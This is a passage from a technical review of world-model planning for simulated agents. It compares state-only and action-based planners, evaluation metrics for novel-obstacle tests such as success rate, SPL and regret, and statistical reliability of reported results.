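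It is harder to tell how much the learned function reduced performance, because the paper does not state whether the score of −4694 came from fixed or varying goals. If the goals were fixed, the loss was 24% larger than the state planner's, which scored −3782. If they varied, the loss was either 20% or 3% larger, because the results table gives the state planner's score as −3907 but the text gives it as −4547. The text also gives −4547 as the score of a model trained on a fixed goal and tested on varying ones, which may explain the discrepancy.

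The check also involved no new obstacle. An inverse dynamics model trained only on free movement would still return an action for a move through a wall, and a good score in open space does not show what happens when that action fails. Du and colleagues warn that learned neural network functions may not infer a wide enough variety of actions.

### Can diverse plans explain the result?

Du and colleagues use the obstacle test to illustrate "the power of diverse plans". Their energy-based planner produced many routes between the same two points, and on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, it found both clockwise and anticlockwise movements to the same goal. An agent with varied plans is more likely to have one that happens to avoid a new obstacle.

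Drawing a fresh plan after each failure could get the agent past the obstacle even if the planner has no information about it. Suppose one plan in ten goes around the obstacle and the agent returns to the same place before each new attempt. Its chance of drawing at least one detour in ten attempts is 65%. If only one plan in fifty goes around, the chance falls to 18%. The agent would also have to follow the detour long enough to get past the obstacle, without replanning halfway and heading back towards it.

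If the planner had an obstacle penalty, varied candidates would help because MPPI needs at least one that goes around the obstacle. If each of 100 independent candidates had a one-in-fifty chance of doing so, at least one would go around it 87% of the time.

So the explanation is plausible in both cases, but it doesn't show that leaving out the actions made the plans diverse. Du and colleagues contrast their approach, which favours variety in the next state, with an established one that favours variety in the actions. For the particle, these are almost the same, because each action is a displacement. An action planner with the same kind of noise and preference for variety should be able to propose much the same routes.

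They also argue that searching over states limits model exploitation, but this probably explains little of the obstacle result. The action planner scored −6.11 on the empty map, close to the state planner's −5.14, so its model seems to have been accurate enough for ordinary movement.

It is therefore unclear how large the obstacle effect is, or whether it comes from planning without actions. Du and colleagues describe their results on planning with energy-based models as "preliminary".

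## How is test-time robustness scored?

Du and colleagues reported only the return as a score for their obstacle test, but an agent that fails can get a higher return than one that succeeds. In a constructed example, an episode lasts 100 steps, the agent starts 1.6 units from the goal, and each step covers 0.05 units. A new wall crosses the direct route 0.5 units before the goal. It extends 0.87 units on each side of the route, so the shortest way round is 2.4 units long and takes 48 steps.

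The *stuck agent* walks straight to the wall and pushes against it until the episode ends. The *detour agent* reaches the goal in 72 steps, 40 more than the direct route would need without the wall, and stays there. Its mean distance from the goal over those 40 extra steps is 1.2 units.

### Return

The return here is the summed negative distance,

$$R = -\sum_{t=1}^{100} d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the straight-line distance to the goal at the start of step $t$. The stuck agent needs 22 steps to reach the wall, which cost it 23.65. The other 78 steps cost 0.5 each, or 39 in total, so its return is −62.65. The detour agent loses 26.4 on the 32 steps that the direct route would also need and 48 on the 40 extra ones, so its return is −74.4. (The −24.8 given earlier for a direct route of 1.6 units counts the distance at the end of each step. Counted at the start, it is −26.4.)

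The stuck agent outscores the detour agent, which reaches the goal, because this return rewards closeness to the goal at every step, even with a wall in between. Each further step lowers the stuck agent's return by 0.5 and leaves the detour agent's unchanged, so the detour agent scores higher in episodes of 124 steps or more. A more direct detour would also score higher than the stuck agent, since the shortest route around the wall scores −44.1. The 2019 scores of −61.94 and −81.24 are returns of this kind, so the planner with the better score did not necessarily reach the goal more often.

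Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommend measuring distance to the goal along the shortest path through the environment, because an agent separated from the goal only by a wall may still have a long way to travel. By that measure, the stuck agent is 1.87 units away while it pushes, and its return is about −191. The detour agent's return can't be lower than −131.4, because an agent that arrives in $k$ steps is at most $0.05k$ units away by the shortest path.

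A *sparse return* ignores progress and gives a reward only near the goal:

$$R_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_t \mathbb{1}[d_t \le r].$$

With $r = 0.02$, the stuck agent scores 0 and the detour agent scores 28, one for each step it spends at the goal. The score therefore rewards reaching the goal and doing so early. With $r = 0.5$, however, the stuck agent would score 78 from the other side of the wall, and the detour agent would score 38 if it approaches the goal directly from the end of the wall. *Diffusion Forcing* (2024) reports that Maze2D, a common set of maze tasks, gives a reward of 1 inside a circle of radius 0.5 around the goal. Those mazes have their own scale, so the two radii are not comparable, but it is worth checking that the circle doesn't extend through a wall.

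Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, the benchmark that introduced Maze2D, use a *normalised score* to put different tasks on one scale:

$$100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Normalized scores set a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. If we use −160, the return of an agent that never leaves the start, as the random score and −44.1 as the expert score, the stuck agent gets 84 and the detour agent gets 74. Rescaling can't change the order of two returns on the same task. Normalized scores can mislead when a tester adds a wall but keeps the reference scores from the empty map, because even an agent that takes the shortest detour then scores below 100.

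### Success, path length and collisions

The *success rate* is the share of $N$ episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within the step limit:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad S_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

An agent that gets stuck at an obstacle scores 0, and one that detours around it and reaches the goal in time scores 1. There is no partial credit for getting close and no penalty for a slow route.

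Researchers define "reaches" differently. Anderson and colleagues want the agent to signal that it has finished, and only then do they check whether it is close enough to the goal, by default within twice its body width. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical threshold in vision-and-language navigation. It also lists an *oracle success rate*, which counts an agent as successful if it comes close enough at any moment, even if it then moves away. Two success rates are comparable only if they use the same distance threshold, step limit and stopping rule.

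Anderson and colleagues also introduced *success weighted by path length* (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path and $p_i$ is the length of the path taken. It rewards arriving by a short route. An agent that succeeds half the time by perfect routes scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds by routes twice as long as necessary. SPL therefore needs the success rate beside it. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes.

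The stuck agent's SPL is 0. The detour agent walked 3.6 units when the shortest path was 2.4, so it scores 0.67. If the tester forgot to recompute the shortest path after adding the wall, $\ell$ would still be 1.6, so the detour agent would score 0.44 and even the best possible route would score only 0.67.

In obstacle tests, SPL doesn't penalize time spent pushing against a wall, because pushing adds nothing to the path length. Even an agent that pauses for 20 steps and then takes the shortest route gets a perfect SPL. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) proposes a time-based measure for this reason, and because the shortest path isn't always the fastest. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that SPL is also stricter on short paths. For example, 0.4 units of wandering lowers the score to 0.80 on a 1.6-unit route but only to 0.86 on a 2.4-unit one. The same amount of wandering therefore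 lowers SPL slightly less when a wall lengthens the route.

The *collision rate* can be the share of episodes with at least one contact or the share of steps that end in one:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{episode}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[c_i > 0], \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{step}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i T_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of steps with a contact in episode $i$ and $T_i$ is the number of steps. The stuck agent collides on 78% of its steps. The detour agent scores 0 if it never touches the wall. If it had to bump into the wall once to find it, the two agents would tie on the share of episodes but remain far apart on the share of steps. An agent that never moves has a perfect collision rate, so this measure also needs the success rate beside it.

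### Drop and regret

An agent may do badly in an obstacle test because it was already bad on the empty map. The *drop* from the obstacle-free baseline allows for this. If $M_0$ is a score without the obstacle and $M_W$ the score with it, then

$$\Delta_{\text{abs}} = M_0 - M_W, \qquad \Delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{M_0 - M_W}{|M_0|}.$$

Both agents would presumably take the direct route on the empty map and score −26.4. Adding obstacles lowers the stuck agent's return by 36.25, or 137%, and the detour agent's by 48, or 182%. The stuck agent's success falls from 1 to 0, while the detour agent's stays at 1. A small drop indicates consistent performance, which can also come from failing on every map.

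Part of a drop is unavoidable, because the wall makes every route longer. *Regret* removes that part by comparing the agent with a planner that knows about the obstacle:

$$\text{Regret} = U_{\text{informed}} - U_{\text{agent}}.$$

Here $U$ can be any score for which higher is better. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea to single decisions, subtracting the expected utility of the planner's choice from that of the best available action. In the example, if the informed planner takes the shortest route, the unavoidable loss of return is 17.7, and the regret is 18.5 for the stuck agent and 30.3 for the detour agent. Regret in return therefore misleadingly ranks the stuck agent above the detour agent, as return itself does. Regret in success reverses this order, since it is 1 for the stuck agent and 0 for the detour agent.

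| Measure | Stuck agent | Detour agent | Which ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −62.65 | −74.4 | Stuck |
| Sparse return (radius 0.02) | 0 | 28 | Detour |
| Normalised score | 84 | 74 | Stuck |
| Success | 0 | 1 | Detour |
| SPL | 0 | 0.67 | Detour |
| Steps with a collision | 78% | 0% | Detour |
| Drop in return | 36.25 (137%) | 48 (182%) | Stuck |
| Drop in success | 1 (100%) | 0 (0%) | Detour |
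| Regret in return | 18.5 | 30.3 | Stuck |
| Regret in success | 1 | 0 | Detour |

Regret can also help to locate a fault. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) takes 128 candidate plans from a planner's final search and runs all of them in the simulator. Let $q$ be the physical error at the end of a plan, $j$ the plan that the planner chose from its predictions, $k$ the plan it would have chosen if it had known the true outcomes, and $m$ the plan with the smallest physical error. Then

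$$q_j - q_m = (q_j - q_k) + (q_k - q_m).$$

The term $q_j - q_k$ comes from the world model and $q_k - q_m$ from the planning objective. If the stuck agent looks only ten steps ahead and minimises straight-line distance, it will stay at the wall even with perfect predictions. If physical error is measured along the shortest path, the agent's regret would then come from the objective, so a better world model wouldn't help.

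*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) divides the regret of the chosen plan by the average regret of a random pick from 64 candidates, so 0 means the best candidate and 1 means no better than chance. A plan that scores 0 still fails if none of the candidates goes around the wall. An agent that has to discover the wall by hitting it can also be scored on adaptation regret, which covers the losses it suffers while learning.

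### Can a model predict well and still plan badly?

All the measures so far score what the agent did. *Rollout error* scores the world model instead. It compares the model's predicted states $\hat{s}_t$ with the true states $s_t$ that follow from the same start and the same actions:

$$E = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t \rVert^2,$$

averaged over many starts. It rewards accurate prediction and can't rank the two agents by itself. Both might use the same model of the empty map, with the detour agent also receiving a penalty for touching the wall.

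Averaging can hide the errors that matter. Suppose one in 40 ten-step rollouts pushes straight against the new wall throughout. A perfect model of the empty map has a squared error of 0.096 on those rollouts and zero on the others, so its average is 0.0024. Another model stops correctly at the wall but places the point 0.05 units off at every step, so its average is 0.0025. The model that ignores the wall scores slightly better, but a planner that relies on it will walk into the wall.

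Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this effect in a grid world where an agent must pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers in the state affect the right decision, and the rest, such as the position of a wandering distractor, are irrelevant. Wang and colleagues added noise to different parts of a perfect model's predictions. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded in 97% and 37% of episodes. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was only −0.25 for total error, but −0.84 for error on the six relevant numbers.

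The planner in that experiment looked up the exact value of each predicted state using only the relevant numbers, so noise in the other six could not affect its decisions. The result therefore proves that equal errors can have very unequal consequences, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary learned models. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found in learned models that the likelihood of one-step predictions doesn't always correlate with control performance.

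In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel, a world model trained on images, and compared three trained versions on TwoRoom. The versions' one-step errors spanned a sevenfold range. The more accurate versions succeeded more often when goals were nearby, but the least accurate version was the best planner by a wide margin when goals were distant. On those distant goals, the other two finished farther from the goal than random actions did. Singh trained with a single seed, so the exact ranking may not hold for the method in general.

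Visual quality is an even weaker guide. *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested video generators as world models in a closed loop, where the agent replans as it moves. The generator produces a video of what each candidate plan would look like, and the agent picks the most promising plan. In the navigation task, the agent receives a picture of a place and has 20 decisions to get within 0.5 metres of where the picture was taken. The test has 144 episodes in 87 indoor scenes, none of which Zhang and colleagues used for further training.

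A vision-language model that chose actions without a world model succeeded in 35.42% of episodes, with an SPL of 25.88%. Adding Wan2.1, a large video generator that takes text prompts, raised success only to 38.19%. After further training on recorded actions and the views that followed them, the same generator reached 45.14%, with an SPL of 32.10%. A version of Wan2.2 with the same kind of training had the best result in this comparison, with 46.53% success and an SPL of 34.61%. Success with a smaller version of Wan2.2 barely changed after this training, going from 38.88% to 38.89%.

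In a separate task, recognising objects that are partly hidden or seen from odd angles, Zhang and colleagues plotted success against the videos' controllability and visual quality. Success rose more clearly with controllability, which they define as the similarity between the predicted view and the view that the action produces. A video can therefore look excellent without showing what the agent's action would do. The finding doesn't mean that prediction accuracy is unimportant, because controllability is a form of it.

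Success in a closed loop also depends on how the planner scores the videos. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model's judgement with a simple comparison between the predicted view and the goal picture, success with the same SVD generator rose from 43.05% to 47.92% and SPL from 30.96% to 39.82%. A success rate therefore measures the whole system, and researchers can credit a difference in success to the world model only if they keep the planner fixed.

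### Success and SPL on unfamiliar geometry

*Beyond Imitation* (Sheng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports success and SPL together for a robot among unfamiliar obstacles. The robot uses a policy that generates paths directly from camera images rather than a planner with a world model, but the scoring problems are the same. The researchers compared a pretrained policy with a version they trained further by reinforcement learning in simulated homes. One test used ten scenes densely filled with cylinders and cubes instead of household furniture. The further-trained policy succeeded in 90.1% of 1,010 tasks, with an SPL of 0.861, compared with 88.1% and 0.851 for the original.

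Dividing SPL by success gives an average efficiency of 0.956 for the further-trained policy and 0.966 for the original. The further-trained policy reached slightly more goals but took slightly less direct routes. Either it keeps a wider margin around obstacles or the additional goals were harder to reach. New obstacles are not necessarily difficult, since the unfamiliar geometry was easier than the homes, where neither policy exceeded 69% even in the training scenes.

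The results in the homes show why a drop in success rate should always be reported with the success rates themselves. From training scenes to unseen ones, the original policy's success rate fell from 60.1% to 52.0%, and the further-trained policy's fell from 68.7% to 58.7%. The original policy had the smaller drop in both absolute terms (8.1 points against 10.0) and relative terms (13% against 15%), yet it succeeded less often in both sets of scenes.

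Reporting both measures also exposes mistakes. SPL cannot exceed the success rate, because each successful episode contributes at most 1. In one table, Sheng and colleagues list a comparison method with a success rate of 0.121 but an SPL of 0.362. The success rate in the next row is also 0.362, so this may be a copying error.

### How reliable is a success rate?

A success rate $\hat{p}$ from $N$ independent episodes has an approximate 95% interval of

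$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N}}.$$

At a 50% success rate over 50 episodes, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 14 points. For the difference between two planners tested on separate sets of 50 episodes, it is about plus or minus 20 points. Narrowing the interval for one planner to plus or minus 5 points takes about 385 episodes. Near 0% or 100%, the normal approximation used for these figures becomes unreliable, and the asymmetric Wilson interval works better. Singh measured 42 successes in 50 episodes, or 84%, with a Wilson interval from 71.5% to 91.7%.

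Many published differences are small by this standard. In the navigation results of Zhang and colleagues, success rates of 46.53% and 45.14% correspond to 67 and 65 successes out of 144. In tests by Sheng and colleagues on a real four-legged robot, the further-trained policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the original in 10, a difference of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 30.

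Using the same starts and goals for both planners makes a comparison more precise, because hard episodes then count against both. The test uses only the episodes that one planner solves and the other fails. Singh's own trained model solved 47 of the same 50 episodes, five more than the 42 above. The test gave $p = 0.0625$, the value when all five disagreements favour the same model, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that looking 30 steps ahead instead of five raised success from 23% to 36%, with 58 episodes gained and 15 lost. Chance would almost never produce so uneven a split, but the longer search did make some episodes worse.

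Pairing does not help if the task changes. Singh ran one trained model from the same 50 starts with two kinds of goal. The model succeeded 84% of the time when the goal came from 25 frames later in each recording, but 8% of the time when the goal was the recording's final target, even though it had three times as many steps.

Scores also vary with the random seeds used in training and evaluation. A training seed fixes the random choices made during training, so different seeds produce different models from the same data and method. An evaluation seed selects the test episodes or the random numbers in the planner's search. Running more episodes gives a more precise score for one model, but testing whether the method reliably produces good models requires more training seeds. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) averages each trained planner's score over three draws of 50 episodes,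 then reports the median over six training seeds. The world models stay fixed, so the results don't include the variation from retraining them.

Singh shows that a result from a single trained model may not hold for another. In a planned comparison of 220 episodes, the success rate was 39 points higher for goals in the agent's own room than for equally distant goals elsewhere ($p = 3.4 \times 10^{-8}$). The advantage fell to 12.7 points when Singh changed the scaling of the actions, and it became a 6.4-point disadvantage with a different trained model. The $p$-value didn't reflect this sensitivity because it accounted only for variation between episodes.

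Obstacle layouts need the same treatment. With $L$ layouts, $K$ training seeds and $N$ episodes in total, the variance of the average success rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{layout}}}{L} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{N}.$$

Running more episodes reduces only the uncertainty from sampling episodes, not the uncertainty from the choice of walls. For example, a hypothetical planner might succeed in 90% of 100 episodes on each of four walls and in 10% on a fifth, for an average of 74%. The margin of error is 3.8 points if the 500 episodes are treated as independent, but about 44 points if the five walls are treated as the sample. A test with only one wall cannot estimate the variation between walls, however many episodes it includes.

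### The smallest useful set of numbers

A report on a novel-obstacle test should state the success radius, the step limit and whether the planner was told about the obstacle, and give at least these results:

1. The success rate with and without the obstacle, on the same starts and goals, with the number of episodes and a 95% interval.
2. SPL in both conditions, using the shortest path that the obstacle leaves open.
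3. The collision rate, by episode or by step.
4. The success rate and SPL of a planner that knows the obstacle, on the same episodes.
5. The number of obstacle layouts and of training seeds, with the spread of success rates across each.

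## Do later comparisons favour leaving actions out of the plan?

The two planners in the 2019 obstacle test differed in too many ways for the test to isolate the effect of leaving out actions. A much larger comparison from 2025 came closer to isolating it. Plans made of states alone did far better for a simulated walking robot and a robot arm, but slightly worse for a point moving through a maze, the task most like the 2019 test. The 2025 comparison added no new obstacles, so it doesn't test how either kind of plan copes with them.

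### How does a diffusion planner work?

The 2025 comparison used diffusion planners, which generate a whole trajectory at once with a network trained to remove noise. Killingberg and Langseth (2026), in *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning*, describe the usual training procedure. It mixes a recorded trajectory $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar a_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar a_k}\,\epsilon,$$

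where $\bar a_k$ shrinks as the noise level $k$ rises, and trains the network to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_k$ and $k$. To make a plan, the planner starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts, while keeping the first state fixed at the agent's current state. For the point on the 2 by 2 map, a random scatter of positions would gradually settle into a path like those in the training data.

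The network imitates both good and bad trajectories, so the planner also needs a way to favour the good ones. It can steer the removal of noise towards a high return, which is called guidance. Or it can sample many plans without guidance and use a critic, a network trained to predict the return, to choose among them.

Diffuser (Janner and colleagues, 2022) generates states and actions together and executes the first action. Decision Diffuser (Ajay and colleagues, 2022) generates only states and uses an inverse dynamics model to find the action. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects the published scores of both. Decision Diffuser scored higher on a set of kitchen tasks for a robot arm (65.8 against 54.1) and lower on mazes for a walking robot (3.0 against 13.3). The two systems also use different kinds of guidance, so neither gap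 can be attributed solely to whether the plan includes actions.

Diffuser keeps actions in the plan, but it samples them together with their consequences instead of computing the consequences from the actions. Its plans can therefore depend on luck, like the gust of wind in the earlier example. If a helpful gust appears in 10% of the recorded trajectories, at least one of 50 sampled plans will almost certainly include it, and the critic will tend to choose that plan. A comparison of Diffuser's scheme with Decision Diffuser's therefore differs from the 2019 experiment, where the action planner had a forward model.

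### States alone or states with actions?

Lu and colleagues trained and evaluated over 6,000 diffusion models on tasks from D4RL. They used grid search and manual tuning to look for the best combination of components, then changed one component of the winner at a time. The winner, Diffusion Veteran, samples 50 plans without guidance by default, each containing only states. The critic picks one, and an inverse dynamics model returns an action that leads towards the plan's next state. The version they compared it with generates states and actions together, as Diffuser does.

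They also varied the stride, the number of environment steps between one planned state and the next. A plan of 32 states looks 31 steps ahead with a stride of 1 and 775 steps ahead with a stride of 25. In Maze2D a point moves through a maze, in AntMaze a simulated robot with several legs walks through one, and in Kitchen a robot arm completes a series of manipulation tasks. The appendix of *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* gives these normalised scores, averaged over the datasets for each task:

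| Task | Stride | States only | States and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 77.5 | 52.3 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 81.3 | 58.3 |
| Kitchen | 4 | 83.8 | 48.9 |
| AntMaze | 1 | 57.8 | 44.2 |
| AntMaze | 5 | 29.6 | 1.6 |
| AntMaze | 15 | 79.4 | 1.1 |
| AntMaze | 25 | 83.2 | 11.3 |
| Maze2D | 1 | 142.4 | 151.1 |
| Maze2D | 5 | 149.2 | 162.0 |
| Maze2D | 15 | 163.6 | 168.4 |
| Maze2D | 25 | 160.9 | 164.5 |

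With each version at its best stride, leaving out the actions raised the score from 58.3 to 83.8 on Kitchen and from 44.2 to 83.2 on AntMaze. On Maze2D, the version with actions scored 3.6 to 12.8 points higher at all four strides, though Lu and colleagues call the two versions comparable. Each score comes from 500 test episodes per dataset. The standard errors are small but cover only variation between episodes, so it's unclear how much retraining the networks would change the scores.

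The advantage of states-only plans on AntMaze depends heavily on the stride: it is about 14 points at a stride of 1 and 78 at a stride of 15. Their scores are also erratic. On one of the large mazes, they scored 2.6 at a stride of 5 and 71.2 at a stride of 15. Comparing states-only plans at a stride of 5 with joint plans at a stride of 1 would have favoured the joint plans.

Because the comparison changes one component at a time, the version with actions uses settings, such as network size, that worked best for the version without them. The result shows that adding actions to Diffusion Veteran makes it worse on Kitchen and AntMaze, but not how well a planner designed around actions from the start would do.

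Other design choices mattered at least as much. Replacing Diffusion Veteran's transformer with a U-Net, the architecture that most earlier diffusion planners used, lowered its best Kitchen score from 83.8 to 32.0, twice the drop from adding actions to the plan. Decision Diffuser also plans with states alone, but it scored 3.0 on AntMaze, compared with 83.2 for Diffusion Veteran.

Lu and colleagues suggest that including actions is a burden when they have many dimensions, because the network then has to model a more complicated joint distribution. This would explain why leaving them out doesn't help with the point agent in Maze2D. But they also tested a simulated hand with around 30 actuated degrees of freedom, where the burden should be heavy, and leaving actions out raised the average score only from 67.9 to 69.5. The version with actions did better on two of the eight datasets and tied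 on a third. The difference may be small partly because both versions scored above 100 on all four datasets recorded from an expert, which left little room for improvement. Even so, the number of action dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

The maze results are limited evidence about new obstacles, because the walls were in the same places in training and testing, so the recorded trajectories already went around them. A high score on AntMaze shows that the robot can walk and can piece together a route from familiar stretches of corridor. If leaving actions out of the plan helps because the planner doesn't have to generate complicated leg movements, there is no reason to expect the same benefit for a point whose action is just a displacement. Results on Maze2D, the closest match to the 2019 particle task, slightly favour keeping actions in the plan.

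### Can the agent carry out a plan made of states?

Diffusion planners that generate only states can also plan impossible moves. This is more likely to matter when the planner chooses among many plans, because the critic may rate an impossible shortcut highly. In *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, Yuan Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a single critic cannot easily both find high returns and reject impossible moves, because the first encourages it to extrapolate beyond the data and the second requires it to stay close to the data.

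Their method, SAGE, adds a separate check when the agent chooses a plan and leaves the diffusion planner as it was. It first trains an encoder $e$ on recorded sequences of states, and then a predictor $f$ that takes an encoded state and an action and predicts the next encoded state. If a plan contains only states, an inverse dynamics model fills in the first few actions. The plan's energy is the average mismatch over its first $K$ transitions:

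$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert f(e(s_{t+k}), a_{t+k}) - e(s_{t+k+1}) \big\rVert_1.$$

SAGE discards the plans with the highest energies. It then chooses the remaining plan with the highest $J - \lambda E$, where $J$ is the critic's score and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the energy penalty.

In the impossible plan for the 2 by 2 map, the point moves 0.064 units at every step, although its limit is 0.05. If the encoder left positions unchanged and the inverse dynamics model shortened each action to 0.05, the predictor would place the point 0.014 units short of each planned state. The energy would be 0.014, compared with zero for a plan with steps within the limit.

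The check works only if the predictor uses the actions, since otherwise a plan could pass whatever its actions were. During training, SAGE therefore also pairs states with actions from other examples and penalises the predictor if its error on these mismatched pairs is too small. To test the result, Yuan Lu and colleagues shuffled the actions within a short window of recorded trajectories. The energy rose sharply inside that window.

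The SAGE paper reports that the method improved diffusion planners on D4RL locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks, using Diffusion Veteran's design to generate and score the plans. This suggests that Diffusion Veteran's critic had been choosing some plans that the agent could not carry out. We can't tell how many from this result, because the energy is also high when the planned states are possible but the inverse dynamics model returns the wrong action.

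SAGE's check would not detect a new wall that the state doesn't include, because it tests whether a move was possible under the recorded dynamics. It also covers only the start of the plan, so even if the predictor accounted for the wall, the check would not detect it until the agent was close.

A planner can also discourage impossible moves during the search by using virtual states, as GRASP and *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* do. Both this approach and SAGE bring a model of the dynamics back into planning, so the choice is not simply between including actions in the plan and leaving them out.

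In a discrete world, an impossible transition could be a jump between two cells that are not neighbours. Killingberg and Langseth's planner generates sequences of discrete states and passes each pair to a learned inverse dynamics model. The model has no correct action to return for such a jump.

### Does the inverse dynamics model copy old habits?

Even when every planned transition is possible, several actions may be consistent with it. The inverse dynamics model then has to choose, and it learns how to choose from the behaviour policy $\pi$ that produced the data. For planned states $m$ steps apart, Bayes' rule gives the distribution it learns:

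$$p(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+m}) = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p_\pi(s_{t+m} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p_\pi(s_{t+m} \mid s_t)}.$$

The data collector's habits make no difference if only one action could have led from the first state to the second, as for the point with a stride of 1. With a longer stride, many first actions could lead to the same later state, and the model will tend to predict the ones the collector usually took. Diffusion Veteran's inverse dynamics model also infers one action from two states, and on AntMaze it did best when those states were 25 steps apart.

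The collector's habits could matter near a new wall. In the earlier five-step example, the point starts just below the wall's upper end and can get past it with one step up and four steps right, if the step up comes early enough. If the collector usually moved right first, the inverse dynamics model returns a step to the right. The point moves to (−0.025, 0.475), and its next step to the right runs into the wall. Replanning from there may well return another step to the right, so that the point never moves up. If the five possible orders had been equally common in the data, the first action would have been upwards a fifth of the time.

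For the maze tasks, Haofei Lu and colleagues trained the inverse dynamics model on the difference between the current and next states, with the current state itself set to zero. They found that this may help the model generalise. Because the model no longer receives the agent's position, it shouldn't form habits tied to a particular place, such as always turning left at one junction, but it also can't learn to act differently beside a wall. Lu and colleagues also found that an ordinary network inferred the actions about as well as a diffusion model. Changing the type of network doesn't remove a habit that is in the data, but more varied data would weaken it.

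### Can an action search avoid model exploitation too?

The energy penalty that Du and colleagues credited with limiting model exploitation doesn't require a search over states. Boney and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty while searching over actions. Their planner chooses actions to maximise

$$\sum_{\tau} \big[\, r(s_\tau, a_\tau) - \alpha\, E(s_\tau, a_\tau, s_{\tau+1}) \,\big],$$

where a learned dynamics model predicts the states, $r$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The energy $E$ comes from a separate network trained on the same transitions as the dynamics model. Training adds noise to a recorded transition and adjusts the network so that the steepest way down its energy surface leads back to the original. Unfamiliar transitions should then have a high energy.

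Boney and colleagues first added the penalty to PETS, an established method that plans with an ensemble of dynamics models. They trained the ensemble for 300 episodes on Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. With CEM as the search method, the penalty raised the return by 19%, from 10,955 to 13,052. The reported spread of each figure was about ±2,800, which is larger than the gain. The penalty did not improve results on three tasks with fewer action dimensions (Cartpole, Reacher and Pusher).

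Boney and colleagues then trained a single dynamics network from scratch, with five random seeds. With the energy penalty, planning performed well on Half-cheetah after 20,000 steps, or 16.6 minutes of experience, and a four-legged robot learned to walk reasonably after 3.3 minutes. PETS and methods that train a policy directly did better on Half-cheetah later in training. They suspect that their agent explored too little, which would be a natural side effect of penalising anything unfamiliar.

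The penalty can also discourage a detour. The energy approximates the negative logarithm of how common a transition is in the data, up to a constant, and this splits into three parts:

$$-\log p(s,a,s') = -\log p(s) - \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log T(s' \mid s,a).$$

The middle term penalises actions that the data collector seldom took. In the earlier example, where most steps in the data go right, the detour's ten upward steps would raise the penalty by $22\alpha$, while a step straight through the new wall would look like any other step in the data. So once the energy also covers actions, searching over actions gives much the same protection from exploitation as Du and colleagues' search over states, and the same bias towards habitual moves.

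Agrawal and colleagues left the planning objective free of any such penalty and changed how the world model was trained. They started from DINO-WM and planned by following the model's gradients, the kind of search that had exploited its errors most. In *online world modelling*, the planner proposes actions, a simulator executes them, and the model trains on what actually happened. *Adversarial world modelling* needs no simulator. It takes a recorded transition from an encoded state $z$ to $z'$ under action $a$, finds small changes to $z$ and $a$ that make the prediction worse, and trains the model to predict $z'$ anyway:

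$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \lVert f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\ a+\delta_a) - z' \rVert^2\Big].$$

They tested each method on 50 trajectories per task. The success rates were:

| Task | Original model, gradient search | After online training, gradient search | After adversarial training, gradient search | Original model, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block) | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
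| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall (two rooms and a door) | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training helped on every task, and it narrowed the gap between the predicted and actual distance to the goal. With it, gradient search matched or beat CEM in about a tenth of the computing time. Some of the leads are small, such as the three-episode lead over CEM on PointMaze. The method also raised the success rate of a different world model, LeWorldModel, from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

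Online training helped only on PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that covering more states is not enough, and that gradient search needs a smoother model. The plots of the planning loss support this, since adversarial training removed many local minima and online training hardly changed them. But the adversarial version received more training, so more online training might have helped. On PointMaze, the adversarial version used 2,000 trajectories and the online version 500. On PushT, they used 20,000 and 6,000. On Wall, the adversarial version went through the data twice instead of once.

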